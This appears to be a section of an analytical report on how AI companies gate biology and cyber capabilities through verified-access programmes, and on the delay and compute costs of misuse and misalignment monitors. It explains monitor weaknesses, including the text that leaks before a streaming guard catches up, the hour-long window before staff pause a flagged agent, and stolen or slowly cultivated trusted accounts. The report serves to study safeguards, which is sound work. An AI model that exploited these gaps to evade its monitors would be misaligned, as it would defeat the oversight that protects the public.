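For biology, the evidence comes mainly from access programmes. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls. For trusted access to biology research, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The virologist may qualify through a university, but a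 researcher without an institution probably can't.

Anthropic's equivalent came after its filters. In late August, more than two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic announced the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Other biologists and chemists could still use only Opus models. By the time of Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply through what Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* calls the Life Sciences Verification Program. Security teams have a separate Cyber Verification Program.

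OpenAI's cyber programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, which OpenAI describes as follows:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations |
| Main uses | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
| General models with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The same models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
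| Specialist cyber models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

An individual who wants Blue access must be an adult with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. They must also turn on a security mode that disables passwords and ordinary account recovery, so someone who loses every key could lose the account. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and organisations can't extend their access to their customers.

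After approval, users generally still have to enable Daybreak for their requests, and some safeguards remain even in Red. OpenAI measured a 92% completion rate for Astra with Blue, but Blue users can't currently get that rate because the tier leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

A freelance penetration tester could therefore face far more interruptions than an employee of a large security company doing the same work. Penetration testing falls under Red, which individuals can't normally join, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the newest models.

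OpenAI has tried to widen access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April 2026 that its cybersecurity programme was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) reports that the company committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support. Subsidies make taking part cheaper, but they don't help people who can't meet the conditions for access.

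Verification also creates a new target for attackers, who may steal a trusted account or deceive the people who check applications. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system for biology modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. It argues that neither identity checks nor monitoring is enough alone, because a verified scientist could gradually turn to misuse unnoticed if no one is monitoring, and a company that detects misuse may be unable to trace it to a person if it hasn't verified its users. The proposal relies on research institutions to vet their own staff, which spares scientists a second bureaucracy but again leaves out people without an institution.

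A company can also use what it already knows about an account, which requires nothing extra from users. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to reduce wrongful blocks. But new customers have little account history, and a patient attacker can build up a good one.

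## Delay and computing cost

Even when the monitor clears the virologist's answer, the check takes time and computing power. The virologist's wait depends on how fast the monitor is and when the system runs it.

### Holding, streaming and reviewing later

Suppose the served model needs 10 seconds to write an answer and the monitor needs 3 seconds to judge it (both numbers are invented). If the system holds the answer until the monitor finishes, the virologist waits 13 seconds and then gets the whole answer at once. An attacker gets only answers that the monitor fails to recognise as harmful.

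If the system checks the answer while it streams, the virologist can start reading almost at once, but the monitor is always slightly behind. If an answer becomes dangerous and the monitor takes 3 seconds to detect this, an attacker receives 3 seconds of harmful text. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 150 tokens, or roughly a paragraph.

If the monitor reviews the conversation afterwards, users don't have to wait for it, but an attacker already has the whole answer. The review can only prevent later harm, for example by leading to a ban.

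To prevent damage by an agent, the system has to hold each command until the monitor has checked it, and the delays add up. If every check took 2 seconds, a task with 300 tool calls would take 10 minutes longer.

For text, there is a compromise between holding and streaming. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a system that shows the user each sentence only after a guard model has checked it, while the served model is already writing the next one. They simulated the delay for an average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, with a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check:

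| When the guard runs | Delay added to writing the answer |
|---|---|
| Once, after the whole answer | 36 ms |
| After each chunk, while the served model waits | 576 ms |
| After each chunk, while the served model writes the next | 36 ms |

The last method works because the guard is faster than the served model. At up to 160 tokens a second, the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk. A reasoning monitor that took 3 seconds per chunk would fall behind immediately and add more than 40 seconds to the same answer. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models delay streaming for a different reason, which is that they need the completed response before they can judge it.

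Unfinished text is also harder to judge. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards that can't see the rest of an answer often block sensitive but harmless content and are weaker against jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues' guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. Those figures come from test sets, but a false positive rate near 7% would make a guard unusable in a product with millions of users.

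### What OpenAI's users experience

In the GPT-5 API, OpenAI may hold answers to flagged users until the answers pass a check, and may check other answers while they stream. If a held answer fails, the user receives no text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety checks*, describes the wait as an initial, mild response to a possible policy violation. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner meanwhile. It may also withhold output when a developer seems to be trying to get around the biology safeguards, so the end user's actions don't always cause the wait.

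With GPT-5.6, the delay could extend to unrelated work. On a help page from the rollout, OpenAI says that sending many potentially risky requests about biology or cybersecurity can trigger temporary checks on every request from the account. A penetration tester might then have to wait for help with an invoice. Further risky activity could prolong the checks. Users could avoid the wait by retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the faster model.

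GPT-6 Astra's activation classifiers can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. OpenAI says streaming resumes if the content is harmless. This spares most users a wait, but an attacker keeps whatever appeared before the pause. API customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain may instead receive an error mid-stream when a cyber request looks suspicious.

OpenAI also runs its safety reasoner asynchronously in some cases, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this as a way to keep products responsive while still being able to intervene. It doesn't specify whether these cases include biology answers.

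### How long a reasoning check takes

OpenAI publishes no latency figures for its misuse monitors, including in the system cards for GPT-5 and Astra. Its help pages say only that a check can take extra time. The available measurements come from research on much smaller guard models.

A guard that doesn't reason can read the text and return a score in one pass. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and 62 milliseconds for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. A reasoning guard must also write its chain of thought, one token at a time, before giving a verdict. A chain of *n* tokens requires about *n* + 1 passes, although the guard can reuse earlier work to reduce the computation in later passes.

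The measured slowdown varies enormously:

- Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters took about 150 times as long as a 2-billion-parameter guard that didn't reason.
- *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds per example with reasoning and 0.067 without, a tenfold difference.
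- The same paper cites earlier work in which unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to the delay, while reasoning limited to one sentence added only 34.9%.

The last result suggests that a developer can avoid much of the delay by keeping the monitor's reasoning short. None of these figures shows how long OpenAI's monitor takes, because its size, hardware and typical reasoning length aren't public.

The extra time may not always improve accuracy. In Na's tests, the guard without reasoning scored slightly higher at detecting harmful responses (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6), while the reasoning guard did better on harmful prompts (78.7 against 75.9). The two guards used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The tests also covered general harms, and reasoning may help more when a monitor applies a detailed policy to borderline virology content.

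### The average cost of two stages

The cost formula for Anthropic's two-stage filter also applies to OpenAI's monitor. With *c*₁ for the topical classifier, *c*₂ for the reasoning monitor and *p* for the escalated share,

average cost = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

In an invented example, the first monitor uses *c*₁ = 1 unit of compute per exchange, the reasoning monitor uses *c*₂ = 100, and 5% of exchanges are escalated. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the reasoning monitor ran on every exchange.

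The reasoning monitor accounts for 5 of the 6 units of computation used per exchange on average, even though it runs on only one exchange in twenty. Halving the classifier's computation would lower the average to 5.5, while halving the share of exchanges it escalates would lower it to 3.5. Adding a second subject, such as cybersecurity, would raise the average to 16 if it brought the escalated share to 15%.

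The published accuracy of OpenAI's 2025 biology classifier shows how much its mistakes add. Let *b* be the share of traffic that is really about biology. With a recall of 96.0%, the classifier correctly escalates 0.960*b*. With a precision of 73.7%, those correct escalations make up 73.7% of everything it sends on, so

escalated share = 0.960*b* / 0.737 ≈ 1.30*b*.

The classifier therefore escalates about 1.3 times as much traffic as is actually about biology. If 4% of traffic were about biology, it would escalate 5.2%, and the average computing cost in the example would be 6.2, compared with 5 for a perfect classifier. The factor of 1.3 applies only if biology is about as common in real traffic as in OpenAI's test set. If it were rarer, the classifier's precision would fall and the factor would rise.

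The formula gives the computing cost of one check, but the monitor runs several checks in each turn. An agent that receives a message, makes 20 tool calls and writes an answer could need 22 checks. The total grows faster still if the monitor rereads all the earlier text at each check. Checking a 160-token answer after every ten tokens means processing 1,360 tokens in total, unless the monitor can reuse its earlier work.

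Some users can wait much longer than the average delay. Suppose a classifier takes 0.05 seconds and escalates 5% of requests to a reasoning monitor that takes 5 seconds. The average delay is 0.3 seconds, but a virologist waits about 5 seconds nearly every time, because almost all of their questions are about biology and are escalated.

### What reading the chain of thought would change

No company appears to have published the cost of giving a misuse monitor the served model's chain of thought. The following analysis uses invented numbers.

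First, a monitor that reads the served model's reasoning has more text to process. If the prompt and answer come to 1,000 tokens, the served model's reasoning to 4,000, and the monitor's own reasoning to 300, the monitor processes 5,300 tokens instead of 1,300, or about four times as many. If its computing cost rises in proportion, *c*₂ goes from 100 to about 400, and the average cost from 6 to about 21. The delay should grow less than the cost, because the monitor only has to read the extra tokens, and a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

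A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can start earlier than one that reads only the output, because the reasoning comes before the answer. Suppose the system holds each answer until the monitor clears it. An output-only monitor starts when the answer is complete and takes 4 seconds. A monitor that reads both starts when the reasoning is complete, spends 8 seconds on it, and then needs only 1 second to check the finished answer.

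| Seconds after the request | Long task | Short task |
|---|---|---|
| The served model finishes reasoning | 20 | 2 |
| The served model finishes the answer | 30 | 5 |
| The output-only monitor clears the answer | 34 | 9 |
| The reasoning-reading monitor finishes with the reasoning | 28 | 10 |
| The reasoning-reading monitor clears the answer | 31 | 11 |

In the long task, the monitor checks the reasoning while the model is still writing, and the user gets the answer 3 seconds sooner. In the short task, the model finishes the answer before the monitor has finished checking the reasoning, so the user waits 2 seconds longer.

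The 3-second gain depends on the shorter final check. Unsafe answers sometimes follow safe-looking reasoning, so a cautious developer might still spend the full 4 seconds checking the answer. The user would then get it after 34 seconds with either monitor. An output-only monitor could also start early by checking the answer while the model writes it. If it then needed only 1 second at the end, it too would finish after 31 seconds.

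If the answer streams, a monitor that reads the reasoning could make the user wait longer for the first words. In the long task, they could appear soon after 20 seconds with an output-only monitor, but would appear after 28 seconds if the system waited for a verdict on the reasoning.

Starting early is more useful for stopping harm than for speeding up harmless answers. The activation probe that Chan and colleagues tested became reliable after about half of the reasoning. In the long task, a similar probe could stop a harmful request after about 10 seconds, before the model had written any of its answer. That would also save the computing power for the other 20 seconds of generation, but the total saving would be tiny because so few requests are harmful. The benefit is greatest for agents, because a monitor could stop a command during the reasoning, before the agent sends it.

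### The computing costs OpenAI has disclosed

In the October 2025 announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI says safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This figure isn't specific to biology, since OpenAI also uses its safety reasoner for self-harm, image generation and its Sora 2 video model. The share may fall after a launch, because OpenAI often starts with strict policies and relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

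OpenAI doesn't define "total compute". If it means all the compute needed to run the products, including the safety reasoning, a 16% share for that reasoning adds about 19% to the compute needed for everything else (16 / 84).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of internal monitoring for misalignment at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, though this varies substantially between workloads. Activation classifiers run on every token and escalate concerns to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning.

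The first percentage is the share of compute that a reasoning monitor takes up in certain launches, and the second is the overhead of a system that also reads the chain of thought. Because they measure different things, the small difference between them doesn't show how much compute reading the reasoning adds. Both are far above the estimate of less than 1% for Anthropic's newest probe-based filter, which suggests that reasoning monitors use a lot of compute even when a first stage that uses little runs before them.

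For its internal system, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. If both steps took the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detected a problem. A pause at that point might be soon enough to limit a long intrusion, but not to prevent a single destructive command.

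OpenAI mentions only a "significant compute cost" for the misalignment monitoring on Astra's external traffic. The external system parallels the internal one, so an overhead of around 20% is a reasonable guess, but customers' tasks may differ a lot from OpenAI's own training and evaluation work. OpenAI doesn't give a typical delay between a harmful action and the monitor's response. It warns that Astra's safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.
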